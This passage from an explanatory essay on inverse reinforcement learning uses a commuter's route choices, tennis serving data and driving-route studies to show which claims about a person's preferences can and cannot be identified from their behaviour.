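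Rerouting the turn is a change of this sort. If the commuter now turns on 50% of mornings, the whole 1.386 is reward for the park, and if they still turn on 80%, it is all reward for turning. At 65%, 0.62 would be for turning and 0.77 for the park. The rerouting doesn't meet the theorem's full condition, since each morning still includes the fork once and a road once, but it shows how the 1.386 is divided between turning and the park.

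The second setting also has to differ enough from the first for a limited record to reveal the difference. With the park reward, the full rerouting shifts the forecast by 30 percentage points, which about a dozen mornings would usually reveal. If the turn instead misses the park on only one morning in twenty, at random and without warning, the forecasts are 78.9% with the park reward and 80% with the turn reward. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 5,000 mornings, or some 20 years of commuting. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the result is only as stable as the system of equations behind it.

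The theorem also assumes that the reward and the noise are the same in both settings and that the agent plans correctly in each. A commuter who kept making the turn out of habit for the first month in the new setting would look like someone who enjoys it.

### A short feature list as a hidden assumption

This ambiguity did not appear when the commuter's reward had a single weight, because the feature list had already removed it. If two sets of weights, θ and θ′, give the same policy, the difference between their rewards, (θ − θ′)·φ(s, a), must be a shaping term. The features in a short list can rarely be combined to form such a term unless some of them duplicate each other, so the weights are usually unique.

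In the Pittsburgh taxi study, the decision to describe routes by 22 features removed unknowns in the reward that the data could not determine. An unrestricted reward would have over 300,000 of these if each road segment counted as a state. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes the same point about maximum-entropy IRL in general, which finds a unique reward only if the analyst restricts the form of the reward, for example to a weighted sum.

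The commuter's single feature was "the trip passes through the park". In the two-step version of the morning, an analyst has to decide at which step to record it. If the feature equals 1 while the car is on the park road, the method returns the park reward. If it equals 1 when the commuter makes the turn, the method returns the turn reward. The feature expectation, the weight and the worst-case loss are the same either way. An analyst could make this decision while formatting the data, without noticing it.

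Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, distinguishes a harmless convention from an assumption. The analyst's unknowns are grouped into classes whose members are indistinguishable under the model. A normalization only picks one member from each class, whereas a feature list also rules out some classes entirely. For instance, if the only feature is a park feature that works the same way every day, no weight can reproduce the behavior of a commuter who takes the direct road only on Fridays.

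Ruling out some rewards is useful because a bad fit can then show the analyst that the list is wrong. It can also settle questions that would otherwise stay open. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) studies forecasts of what firms would do if market conditions became more volatile. An unrestricted reward leaves these forecasts undetermined, but the formulas economists use determine most of them, provided the formulas are correct. A good fit is some evidence that they are correct, but it doesn't help the analyst decide where to record the park feature, because both versions fit equally well.

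### Which claims hold for every reward that fits

Under Gao's test, a quantity does not depend on the normalization if it has the same value for every reward in a class. If it varies within the class, any single value an analyst reports comes from the normalization convention.

Shaping leaves the differences in total reward between policies unchanged, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Along any path, it adds β h(s₁) − h(s₀) at the first step, β² h(s₂) − β h(s₁) at the second, and so on. The intermediate terms cancel and leave −h(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount.

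Van der Laan and colleagues point out that an analyst can compare policies this way without finding the true reward, by using ln π in its place. Under the log-policy reward, a policy of turning into the park every morning scores −0.22 per morning, and the commuter's actual behavior scores −0.50. Under the park reward, they score 1.39 and 1.11. The difference is 0.28 in both cases.

Every reward that fits the behavior would also give the same change in value if an option were removed, for example if the city closed the direct road. Whether that change is a loss or a gain still depends on how the noise is explained, and no choice of normalization affects that.

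Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which forecasts under changed conditions hold for every reward that fits the observed behavior. Forecasts hold in this way when the analyst adds a known amount to some rewards or removes an action. For example, if something made the turn worse by exactly one unit of reward, the commuter would turn on 60% of mornings, whichever fitting reward is correct. The amount has to be in units of reward, so for a toll in dollars the analyst must first know how much reward a dollar is worth to the commuter.

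Rewards that fit the same behavior generally give different forecasts when the dynamics change, as with the rerouted turn, or when rewards change by a percentage. Suppose the city cuts down half the trees and the park becomes half as enjoyable. With the park reward, the forecast falls to 67%. With the turn reward, it stays at 80%, because driving through the park was worth zero and halving zero changes nothing. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a similar finding by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, that the usual normalizations seriously bias forecasts when the dynamics or the discount factor change.

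These errors can be large. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated firms that decide whether to enter a market, then fitted the behavior with different costs set to zero. Each fitted model reproduced the firms' behavior exactly. But when the researchers added a subsidy that cut entry costs by a percentage, the model with fixed costs set to zero exaggerated the subsidy's effects on turnover and welfare. The model with scrap values set to zero could even predict effects in the wrong direction.

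Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in data on American farmland. An earlier model of when landowners plant crops had assumed that some of the costs of switching land use were zero. They tested that assumption using land resale prices as an additional measure of value, and rejected it. The corrected model and the original predicted the same long-run response of planting to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted effects in opposite directions from a higher cost of replanting crops, which a fertilizer tax might cause.

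Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that a change in someone's welfare can remain undetermined even when every reward that fits the observed behavior gives the same forecast. Percentage changes in welfare are even less reliable, because they also depend on where the scale puts zero. Gao compares them to temperatures: a rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. For a commuter with hidden reasons, closing the direct road lowers the value of a morning from 1.61 to 1.39, a loss of 14%. Adding 10 to the reward of both roads changes no choice, but it reduces the loss to 2%.

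Ratios and amounts of money survive better because the unknown scale cancels. Suppose later records showed that each dollar of toll has a weight of −0.693. The loss of 0.22 from the closure would then be worth about 32 cents a morning. If the commuter's temperature and rewards all doubled, both numbers would double too, and the answer would still be 32 cents. Gao shows that this works in the standard softmax model but warns that it can fail in richer models, such as those where tastes vary between people.

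Applied to the commuter, the test sorts claims as follows:

| Claim about the commuter | Same for every fitting reward? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the park turn on 80% of mornings | Yes | Every fitting reward gives this policy |
| Gets more reward from the whole park trip than from the whole direct trip | Yes | The totals always differ by 1.386 at a temperature of 1 |
| Would turn on 60% of mornings if turning became one unit worse | Yes | The change is a known amount |
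| Enjoys being in the park | No | The turn reward gives the park zero |
| Likes the park, as opposed to disliking the direct road | No | Only the difference between the roads affects choices |
| Would turn less often if the turn bypassed the park | No | The forecast can be anything from near 0% to near 100% |
| Likes the park more than a neighbor who turns on 60% of mornings | No | The neighbor's choices may be noisier |
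| Would lose 14% of a morning's value if the direct road closed | No | The percentage depends on the zero point |

The second row supports reading the recovered reward as a preference. Potential shaping can move the 1.386 from the park to the turn, but cannot remove it from the trip. If the softmax model is true of the commuter, the commuter ranks the park trip above the direct trip by a definite amount relative to the noise. The record doesn't show why, and a forecast for a new road layout depends on the reason.

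Every "yes" in the table assumes that the commuter chooses by the softmax rule, so none of them shows whether the commuter likes parks or chooses by rolling a die. Without the analyst's assumption about how rewards turn into choices, more rewards would fit the same behavior.

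## Whether behavior can separate what people want from how they choose

Once an analyst stops assuming the softmax rule, every reward function fits the commuter's record. A reward function describes what a person wants, and what researchers call the planner turns it into choices. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including skill, foresight, beliefs about the roads, biases and slips. MCE IRL assumes the planner is the softmax recursion and solves for the reward, but nobody observes either the commuter's reward or the commuter's planner.

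### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the planner as a second unknown. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p makes (p, R) compatible with π, because a planner can return π whatever the reward.

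Here are four of the pairs that fit the commuter:

| Planner | Reward for a park trip (direct trip = 0) | Park rate | Road with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.386 | 80% | Park |
| Reversed softmax | −1.386 | 80% | Direct |
| Ignores the reward | 0 | 80% | Neither |
| Ignores the reward | −100 | 80% | Direct |

The reversed planner picks each action with probability proportional to exp(−Q), so it favors whatever brings the least reward. For the commuter in the second row, the park's reward is ln 4 lower than the alternative's, yet this commuter enters the park four times as often as they avoid it. The first commuter behaves identically but likes the park, so a helpful friend would suggest the park more often to the first commuter and less often to the second. The forecast and its worst-case loss of 0.50 nats per morning are the same in all four rows.

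A helper acting on the commuter's behalf has no comparable guarantee. Suppose each road's reward lies between −1 and 1, and the helper must choose a road without knowing which reward is right. Always choosing the park could give the commuter 2 less reward per morning than the better road. Tossing a fair coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule has a smaller worst case. This is an instance of a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), used by Armstrong and Mindermann, that whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. The helper would toss the same coin without ever having watched the commuter, so a record that lets a forecaster guarantee 0.50 nats is no use to a helper who assumes nothing about the planner.

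### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle, Occam's razor, does not rule out the pairs above, even though most of them look contrived.

They start with three pairs that fit any fixed pattern of behavior. The commuter, for example, drives through the park from Monday to Thursday and has an errand on the direct road every Friday.

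- An indifferent planner with zero reward. The commuter wants nothing and simply follows this weekly pattern.
- A greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the road the commuter takes that day and 0 for the other. Whatever the commuter does is exactly what the commuter wants.
- The same planner and reward, both negated. The planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and the road the commuter takes is worth −1. The commuter always does the less welcome thing.

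The log-policy reward reproduces the behavior of a commuter who chooses at random, just as the greedy pair's reward reproduces deterministic choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate because anyone could construct them for any behavior without learning what the person wants.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program that produces a compatible pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions also turn the policy into each of the three degenerate pairs, so these pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

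This also weakens Ng and Russell's argument that a reward is often the most succinct description of a task. The shortest program for a chess master's policy may well contain the rules for winning and a search for good moves. But then the indifferent planner can contain that same program and be paired with a reward of zero. A goal that is short to describe makes the policy simpler, and this simplifies every degenerate pair equally.

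Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair, one that matches human judgments about when people act irrationally, is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main reason is that such a pair must specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include both effects at the right strength. The commuter at the fork is too simple to illustrate this, because "softmax with ln 4" is about as short as "park on 80% of mornings".

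Even in the fork example, a preference for simplicity can hardly distinguish a commuter who likes the park from one who dislikes it. For any pair (p, R) of planner and reward, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R) and needs only two more minus signs to describe.

All these results depend on the programming language. Complexity in two languages differs by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is very long. Their propositions therefore apply to languages in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages.

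A language with short words for habit, hunger and forgetfulness may be just as reasonable for describing people, but its designer would be building in knowledge of human psychology that did not come from the commuter's record. Changing the measure of simplicity has not solved the problem either. Counting a program's running time still leaves the indifferent pair simple. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex excludes the three standard pairs, but it allows mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

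### Why more environments do not help

Cao and colleagues proved that observing someone under two sets of dynamics can reveal a great deal about their rewards when the planner is known. For example, it can show whether the commuter enjoys the park or the turn. But the mirror-image pair, which combines negated rewards with a reversed planner, gives the same policy as the original pair in every environment, because negating all the rewards changes the sign of every Q-value and the reversed planner changes it back.

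Suppose the city reroutes the turn so that it bypasses the park, and the commuter now turns on 50% of mornings. This fits both a softmax commuter who no longer gains anything by turning and a reversed commuter who no longer loses anything by it. Or suppose a $2 toll on the original park road lowers the park rate to 50%. The softmax commuter then dislikes paying by 0.693 per dollar, while the reversed commuter likes paying by the same amount but tends to choose the option with the lower reward. Each experiment narrows down the reward for a given planner without favoring either planner.

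A Bayesian analysis makes the assumption about planners explicit in the prior. If an analyst initially considers the softmax commuter 1,000 times more likely than the reversed one, the odds remain 1,000 to one however many mornings and cities the analyst observes. The analyst can still dismiss the reversed commuter, but the reason must come from something other than the choices.

### How wrong a planner can be

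Real people are not reversed choosers, but they may match the assumed planner only roughly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a slight error in the model of behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For three standard planners (perfect optimization, the maximum causal entropy policy, and a related softmax rule called Boltzmann rationality), they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's actual policy may depart from the model before the inference fails. They do this for a strict standard, which requires the inferred reward to be equivalent to the true one, and for a graded standard, which measures the distance between the two.

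The commuter shows why no single answer covers every case. Suppose that on some mornings the commuter is on autopilot and turns into the park without choosing, and follows the softmax rule on the rest. If s is the share of autopilot mornings, the true weight is ln((0.8 − s)/0.2), while the analyst, who knows nothing of the autopilot, still reports 1.386:

| Mornings on autopilot | Park rate on the other mornings | True weight |
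|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.386 |
| 5% | 79% | 1.32 |
| 20% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 33% | −0.69 |

If the commuter is on autopilot on only a few mornings, the analyst's inference suffers little. At 70% of mornings, the commuter actually prefers the direct road, but the analyst infers the opposite. The same table applies if police close the direct road on that share of mornings and the analyst doesn't know. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who show that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic in some cases.

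The weight is more sensitive to mistakes about rare choices. Someone who takes the stairs on 99% of days gets a weight of ln 99, or 4.60. If nine in ten of the elevator rides are slips, the true weight is ln 990, or 6.90. Misjudging fewer than one day in a hundred would therefore make the weight too low by half its reported size.

Skalse and Abate note that such errors need not matter for imitating someone, because an inferred reward can help with imitation without matching the person's intentions. The errors do matter for learning what the person wants. Skalse and Abate also report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors in rewards inferred with wrong models of human behavior, and that better models reduced those errors. These results are a reason to improve the planner, but Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to perfect it, since a complete account of how preferences lead to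 behavior would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science.

### People who change their minds about the future

Discounting is one well-studied way people depart from the standard planner. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, with the same discount factor at every step. Behavioral research suggests that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k.

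*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 for going home. What the person does depends on how they plan. A resolute person follows the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it.

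All three have the same reward function. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting cannot explain the naive person's behavior with these rewards, because an exponential discounter never pays for a plan and then abandons it without learning anything new. To make buying a membership and going home optimal, the analyst would have to mistake the person's planning error for a preference and conclude that the person likes, or at least doesn't mind, paying for memberships.

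Knowing the correct form of discounting does not fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment with a fixed end, each possible reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behavior in this person but a different best policy under exponential discounting. This requires only that the person and the exponential discounter give different relative weights to the next step. The ambiguity resembles potential shaping, and a short feature list could remove it. It is still a problem for a helper who wants to know what would be best for the naive gym member without the self-defeating change of mind, because that question involves a different discount function. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the analyst has the wrong discount function.

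### Mistaken beliefs on the tennis court

False beliefs can also look like unusual preferences. A commuter who wrongly thinks that roadworks close the direct road four days a week gets the same park weight as one who likes parks, and choices alone cannot separate the two explanations. In a problem with ten states and two actions in each, a policy has only ten free probabilities, but there are 201 unknowns to infer: 20 for the reward function, 180 for the person's beliefs about where each action leads, and one for the discount factor. Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that in some cases they can instead assume that they know the reward and infer the beliefs.

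Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, did this for professional players, taking the reward to be 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. A server can aim to the receiver's left, right or body. If both players use the best possible strategies, all three directions must give the same chance of winning, because otherwise the server would use the better one more. They rejected this equality for most of the elite pairs they tested. They estimated that a serving strategy exploiting the differences would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic did not adapt.

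Anderson and colleagues investigated why players fall short of optimal play by fitting models in which the server maximizes the chance of winning, subject to Gumbel shocks like those in the random utility model. The unknowns included the server's beliefs about how often a serve in each direction lands in and wins the point. The fitted beliefs differed from the actual success rates, but players chose nearly optimally given those beliefs. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall mainly to wrong beliefs rather than an inability to optimize. An analyst who instead assumed correct beliefs and fitted the reward would have concluded that many players enjoy serving in particular directions.

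*Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) uses data from the same project but makes the opposite assumption. It studies a different decision, how much risk to take on a serve. A riskier serve is more likely to miss but also more likely to win the point outright. Klaassen and Magnus (2009) found that players do not quite maximize their chance of winning, and called the gap inefficiency. Dupuy assumes that players maximize perfectly and explains the gap by a taste for long rallies. The estimated taste is positive for 119 of 151 players, and statistically significant for 76 of those. Without it, a player's match win rate would rise by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the US Open by about $33,000.

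The same gap in performance can thus be interpreted as error or enjoyment, depending on what the analyst holds fixed. Dupuy offers some support for enjoyment from outside the serving data, including players' remarks and the roughly 90% of training time that top players spend on baseline rallies. This evidence is suggestive, although players might also practice rallies because they are hard. The two tennis studies could both be right, since a player can misjudge serve directions and also enjoy long points. Researchers dispute whether there is anything to explain about serve directions. Anderson and colleagues report that Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), using nearly 500,000 serves, found the equal win rates that theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues attribute their own result partly to treating a service game as a connected sequence rather than as separate points.

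### Demonstrators who are still learning, or not very good

The commuter may also have moved to the city recently. Suppose a newcomer takes both roads equally often for the first 50 mornings, then takes the park road on 80% of mornings. After 100 mornings, the newcomer has taken the park road 65% of the time, which gives a weight of 0.62. The weight rises to 1.21 after 500 mornings and 1.34 after 2,000, as the effect of the early exploration slowly fades.

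Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove results like this for two kinds of learner. One is a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. An observer can find out what this learner likes best by copying its latest choice, but may never learn anything else about its preferences. A learner who takes the park road every day could love the park or be indifferent between the roads, and would have no regret either way.

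The other learner chooses by a softmax rule, using estimates that converge to the true reward. The observer can recover this learner's whole reward function from the logarithms of how often it has chosen each option, with an average error that shrinks toward zero. The guarantee is weaker when the learner rarely chooses some option, and it requires the observer to know how noisy the learner's choices are and to fix the zero point of the reward.

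The contrast shows how much the inferred rewards depend on the assumed planner. The softmax learner's choices reveal more about its rewards because it still picks bad options, but less often the worse they are. If its mistakes had another cause, such as a confusing junction, the same calculation would wrongly treat them as evidence of what it prefers.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes less. It uses a declared limit on how far each demonstrator's behavior falls short of the best possible, without specifying how people make mistakes. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

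Suppose the commuter's rewards for the two roads are non-negative and add up to 1, and someone vouches that the commuter loses at most 0.1 per morning. The park's reward must then lie between 0.44 and 0.75. This rules out a strong dislike of the park and the more extreme mirror images, but it still allows a mild dislike. For a neighbor who always takes the park and loses at most 0.02, the lower limit would rise to 0.49. Equal rewards for both roads would still fit, because neither choice would then lose anything.

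Kim and colleagues prove that with suitable demonstrators, the rewards their method does not rule out are close to rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. They also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method keeps a constant error while their own method's error can be made as small as desired. Maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. But Kim and colleagues' guarantee depends on limits that come from outside the data and must not exclude the true reward. It also assumes that all the demonstrators share that reward, though different people may want different things.

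### Where the missing assumption could come from

Dietrich and List's comparison with electrons suggests the reply that every science relies on assumptions to infer things nobody observes. Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept this. They write that their result is "no reason for despair", since there are many options between assuming softmax choice and assuming only simplicity.

Physicists can often test rival assumptions by finding a case where the predictions differ, but a planner-reward pair and its mirror image make the same predictions about everything the commuter will do, including what the commuter says. If the commuter says "I like the park", the analyst still has to assume that a planner that reverses wants on the road does not also reverse them in conversation. Natural selection does not help either, because it acts on behavior, and two commuters who behave the same way would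 survive equally well.

Evidence about a person's inner workings might separate wants from choices better than behavior does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and judge from his confidence that he will. Both versions of Alice are rational, but they have opposite rewards and different beliefs. Examining her mental procedure could show which version is real, if we knew which part of it represented the cards and which part represented Bob's manner.

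A functionalist can answer the mirror image more briefly. If wanting the park is simply being in the state that normally leads people toward it, then the "reversed" commuter wants the park too, and the minus signs are only a difference in notation. This is a good reason to ignore reversed planners. It helps less with the commuter on autopilot or the one who is wrong about the roadworks, because in those cases we need to know which of several normal causes led to the turn.

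Another reply is that an analyst could try to build into IRL the assumptions people use to judge one another's mistakes. People make these judgments all the time and often agree. For example, nobody thinks that a driver who misses an exit while arguing wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that people cannot have learned these "normative assumptions" from observation alone.

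That would probably settle the obvious cases, but people disagree about harder ones, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with older studies. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can affect how people describe their own values. The commuter's colleagues might all agree that habit plays some part in the morning drive, but the table of autopilot mornings requires a specific percentage, and they have no shared view on whether it is 20% or 70%.

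The most practical reply is to learn the planner from tasks where the goal is known. Suppose a researcher pays the commuter $1 for each correct choice of the faster road in a driving game, and the commuter is right 95% of the time. A reversed chooser who wanted the dollar would be wrong 95% of the time, so the result rules out that planner. It also lets the researcher convert reward weights to dollars. One dollar is worth ln 19, or 2.94, so a park weight of 1.386 corresponds to about 47 cents.

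This adds information, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that the commuter chooses in the same way at the fork as in the game. If the commuter is half asleep in the mornings and the choices are twice as noisy, the park is worth 94 cents. The second is that the researcher is right about the goal in the game. Dupuy argues that most professional tennis players want something besides winning, even though winning looks like a clear goal. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges.

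## Whether forecasts under changed conditions are evidence of preferences

Choices alone can't separate what the commuter wants from how the commuter chooses, but an analyst can still test whether a fitted reward predicts choices after conditions change. There is no particular reason to expect a mere summary of past mornings to predict what the commuter does at a rebuilt junction. If the weight of 1.386 predicted this correctly, it would seem to have captured more than the rate of past choices. Economists who read recovered rewards as preferences often appeal to such successes.

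### Forecasting and explaining

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave the classic argument for wanting more than a summary. Forecasters fitted equations to past economic data and used them to predict the effects of new government policies. Lucas objected that the fitted relationships partly reflected how people had adapted to the old policies, so a new policy would change those relationships. The commuter's 80% is this kind of relationship, because it depends on where the roads lead.

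*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Lucas's argument as a reason to estimate preferences, which economists hope will stay the same when a policy changes. It also allows that if past policies varied enough, a summary of behavior can forecast behavior under some new policies. A city that had already tried many tolls on the park road could look up the park rate at each toll and forecast the rate at the next toll without a reward function.

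In the 2010 article *To Explain or to Predict?*, the statistician Galit Shmueli drew a related distinction between explanatory modeling, which tests causal claims, and predictive modeling, which aims to forecast new observations accurately. A false model can forecast better than the true one if data are scarce and the effect it leaves out is small.

Suppose the commuter takes the park turn on 82% of dry mornings and 78% of wet ones, and half of all mornings are wet. Ignoring the weather adds about 0.00125 nats per morning to a forecaster's expected log loss. Estimating the two rates separately requires one more parameter, which adds about 1/(2n) nats per morning after n recorded mornings. These two amounts are equal when n is 400, so for the first year and a half the forecaster who wrongly ignores the weather usually predicts better.

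### What each kind of test can show

Tests of a recovered reward differ in how much changes between the fitting and the forecast:

| What changes | Example | A rival that might do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (held-out data) | Next month's mornings at the fork | A count of past turns |
| The situation (new states) | A fork in another town, with a park on one side | Imitation of choices at similar forks |
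| Where actions lead (changed dynamics) | The turn no longer leads through the park | Another reward that fits both layouts |
| One cause, set by lot (randomized intervention) | A toll on mornings drawn at random | A table of park rates at earlier tolls |

The minimax guarantee covers only held-out data. Its adversary has to keep the observed feature expectations and the known dynamics, and both can change in the other tests. The proof that all matching behaviors cost the forecaster the same also gives the cost of behaviors that don't match. If the commuter's park rate becomes q while the roads stay the same, a forecaster who still says 80% has an expected loss per morning of

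ln 5 − 1.386q

A forecaster who keeps predicting 80% has an expected log loss of 0.50 nats while the true rate is 80%. If the rate changes to 20%, the expected loss rises to 1.33 nats, although a forecaster who knew the new rate would lose only 0.50. The theorem puts no limit on how far the rate may move.

The loss depends on the new mornings only through the park rate, so we can't use a good held-out score to distinguish a commuter who loves parks from one who chooses by rolling a die.

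New states cause a different problem because the guarantee covers only the average loss over the recorded mix of situations. It can hold for the week but fail on a particular day. For the commuter who has an errand every Friday, an analyst who tested the forecast only on Fridays would find a loss of 1.61 nats, more than three times the average. The guarantee does not cover a fork the commuter has never reached.

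When the dynamics change, even the formula for the loss can fail. The forecaster computed V, the value of each state, from where actions led under the old dynamics, so the terms that cancelled in the proof may no longer cancel.

Randomization deals with a weakness in historical records. If the city has charged the toll only on festival days, when the park is crowded, a low park rate on those days could be due to the crowds. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) describes this as a general problem, since past policies came about under pressures that may not affect a new one. It represents an intervention by deleting the equations that normally determine a variable and setting the variable directly. Choosing toll days by lot does the same thing in practice, because festivals then have no influence on the toll.

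### Held-out routes

In the Pittsburgh taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues fitted and tested their model on trips by the same drivers over the same roads. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest, and tested them on the remaining 7,403. They gave the model the origin and destination of each test trip and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took.

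Rawat and Rust write that the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths. The figure behind this, 78.79%, is the average share of a route's distance that the prediction matched. By a stricter count, the prediction matched at least 90% of the distance on 52.98% of trips:

| Model | Average distance matched | Trips matched at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
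| Softmax at each junction, with an optimal route afterward | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The gains over the other models were statistically significant. But the fastest-route model, which assumes that taxi drivers minimize travel time and uses no data on what they do, already matched 72% of the distance. The fitted weights improved on this by about six percentage points.

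Ziebart and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the drivers' actual routes. The average log probability was −6.85 for maximum entropy and −7.91 for the junction-by-junction softmax, so the maximum-entropy model typically gave the actual route almost three times the probability. For a fixed set of trips, the maximum-entropy model's score depends on the drivers' routes only through their average feature counts. The comparison therefore supports the choice of model but doesn't show that the drivers cared about the features.

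In a much larger test, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from a two-week period, with the training and evaluation sets separated by date. Its main result is a 16–24% improvement in "route quality" relative to a hand-tuned baseline. The paper measured route quality by how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveler took, and did not ask travelers whether the routes were better. Exact matches rose from about 43% to 50% for driving worldwide, and from about 45% to 56% for mopeds and other two-wheelers in a smaller set of regions.

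Whether better prediction is evidence of preferences also depends on the source of the improvement. In nine test areas, the baseline matched 42.7% of car trips exactly. A reward built as a weighted sum of general features, such as travel time and road type, raised this to 45.5%. The full model, which added a neural network and a separate weight for every road segment, reached 50.3%. Some of the segment weights correct the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a convenient road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes. The model offset this with a large positive reward on the gated segment.

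The test also provides little evidence about how drivers plan, because three planners did about equally well. With the full reward model, Bayesian IRL matched 49.9% of car trips exactly, maximum entropy matched 50.1%, and the method that Barnes and colleagues introduced matched 50.3%. Their method considers many routes for a limited number of steps and assumes the best route beyond that. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, but the gap is too small to be strong evidence for this.

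Another reason for caution is that the trips come from people using the app's navigation mode, who had a suggested route in front of them. Some may have been like the commuter who turns into the park because an app suggests it. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fitted rewards will not reflect what users really prefer.

### New destinations and new regions

Both driving studies go somewhat beyond held-out data, because one set of weights has to serve every destination. This is an advantage over storing what drivers do. Barnes and colleagues point out that a full table of rewards covers every destination with about |S||A| entries, while a separate policy for each destination needs about |S|²|A| in total. For the Pittsburgh map, the reward table would have about 900,000 entries, one for each possible move between road segments, and the policies would have about 270 billion.

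Given a map and a destination, an analyst can use a reward to forecast a taxi's route to an address where no driver has been before, which a model of pure habit can't do. If the same trade-off between time, turns and road types predicts routes to many different places, the reward's weights have captured something about drivers that persists from trip to trip. This is better evidence for a preference than any number of repeated choices at the same fork in the road.

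However, the analyst supplied the most important goal, reaching the airport, so the taxi model only had to predict how a driver would get there. Imitation can also generalize if it uses the right features. For example, a learner that copies choices at junctions, with the direction of the destination as an input, will make some sensible forecasts for new addresses.

Transfer between regions was less successful. Barnes and colleagues fitted separate weights for different parts of the world, and accuracy fell when they used one region's weights in another. They attribute the drop to local preferences. Drivers in Cairo and Syracuse could well have different tastes, but the drop doesn't show that they do, because it could also come from differences between the roads. A feature such as road type can mean different things in the two cities, and a weight on one particular segment is useless anywhere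 else.

### A damaged ant and a simulated hospital

Rawat and Rust recount a well-known test under changed dynamics that used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In 2018, Fu, Luo and Levine compared two ways of learning from demonstrations, then disabled two of the ant's legs. An ant trained by generative adversarial imitation learning, which matches the demonstrator's behavior, failed completely, while one retrained on a recovered reward developed a new crawling gait.

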